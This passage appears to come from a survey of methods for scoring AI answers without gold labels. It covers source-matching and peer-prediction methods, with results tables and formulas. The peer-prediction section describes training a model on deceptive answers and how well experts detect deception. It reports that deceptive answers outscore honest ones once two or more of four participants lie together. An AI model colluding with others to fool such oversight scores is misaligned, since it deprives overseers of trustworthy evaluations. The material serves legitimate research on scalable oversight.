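| Domain | Agents and items | Rank correlation between sparse and full fits | Faithful agent ranked above a problematic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical papers (PubMed) | 30 and 200 | 0.972 | 96.7% |
| Translations of books (OPUS) | 31 and 186 | 0.983 | 93.8% |
| Peer reviews of research papers (ICLR) | 29 and 100 | 0.950 | 64.6% |

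The sparse fits used 33 percent of the agent–item scores, and the full fits used 80 percent. The 0.972 therefore shows that the method produces a similar ranking with less data, but it does not show that the ranking is correct. The last column compares average scores with what the agents were instructed to do, where chance would be 50 percent. On peer reviews, the ranking was nearly as stable as in the other domains but only slightly better than chance at identifying faithful agents.

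Robertson and Koyejo's method may have done poorly on peer reviews because two honest reviewers can raise different points about the same paper, while two honest summarisers mostly report the same ones. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the result to compression, since a review is about a twentieth of the length of the paper. That explanation is less likely because their method worked well on a set of news summaries with almost the same compression.

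*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) presents an earlier method that also measures how much information a response shares with a reference, which needn't be a gold label. One version counts only information beyond the abstract of the paper under review, so a review doesn't score higher for repeating the abstract. This version still depends on the reference containing worthwhile judgements.

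### Peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how well it helps to predict other models' answers. Several language models, the participants, answer the same question. Another language model, called the expert, calculates the probability of one participant's answer, the target, before and after reading another participant's answer, the source. The source receives

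log P(target | source) − log P(target)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.02 to 0.08, the source scores log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.01, the score is −0.69. The method repeats this for all pairs of participants. It needs no categories, because a language model can assign a probability to any text, including a new answer.

The idea is that a knowledgeable participant can help the expert predict both correct answers and common mistakes. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a weak participant's answer doesn't help much to predict a better one.

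In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet the method outperformed training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Small experts were often better than large ones at detecting deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. An ordinary judge did worse than chance at identifying deceptive participants when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size.

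The scores were worse at identifying correct answers. Across 85 subject areas, average scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.50, but the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert.

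The method's guarantee concerns incentives. If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by lying. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, provided there are enough participants and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population. A sufficient number of each is

(16B/ε) × log(B/ε + M/δ)

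Here B limits how strongly answers can be related and how much beliefs can differ, ε is the most a liar could gain, M is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With B = 5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a question with four options needs 720 participants and 720 experts. If the answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it needs roughly 800,000 of each. The method may work with far fewer, but this theorem doesn't account for its success in small experiments.

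The guarantee also covers only one participant lying alone. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two or more participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Participants that are near-copies of each other and share an honest mistake could cause the same problem, since each one's answer predicts the others' very well.

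### What replaces the gold label

Of these methods, only grouping answers for an NRM estimates what a particular wrong answer indicates about ability. The others turn each answer into a mark, a comparison or a prediction score. They can handle longer and more varied texts, but each assumes something different about what a good answer looks like.

| Method | Source of the score | Assumption in place of a gold label | Main weakness |
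|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of answers with an NRM | Slopes estimated from the respondents | Abler respondents move towards the correct group, and the direction of the scale is known | Rare or new answers have no usable slope |
| Rubric levels with a partial credit or graded response model | The judge's marks | The judge places answers in the right order of merit | The judge's errors become part of ability |
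| Shared criteria (Schmidt and colleagues) | The judge's comparisons and yes-or-no answers | The judge applies the criteria in the same way to every query | Calibration can't correct the order within a query |
| Matching responses to sources (Robertson) | The judge's ability to tell real pairs from shuffled ones | Better responses preserve more of the information that others also report | Good responses may legitimately differ |
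| Peer prediction (Qiu and colleagues) | The expert's change in predicted probability | Honest, informed answers help to predict other answers, and deceptive participants do not dominate | Participants can predict each other's shared mistakes |
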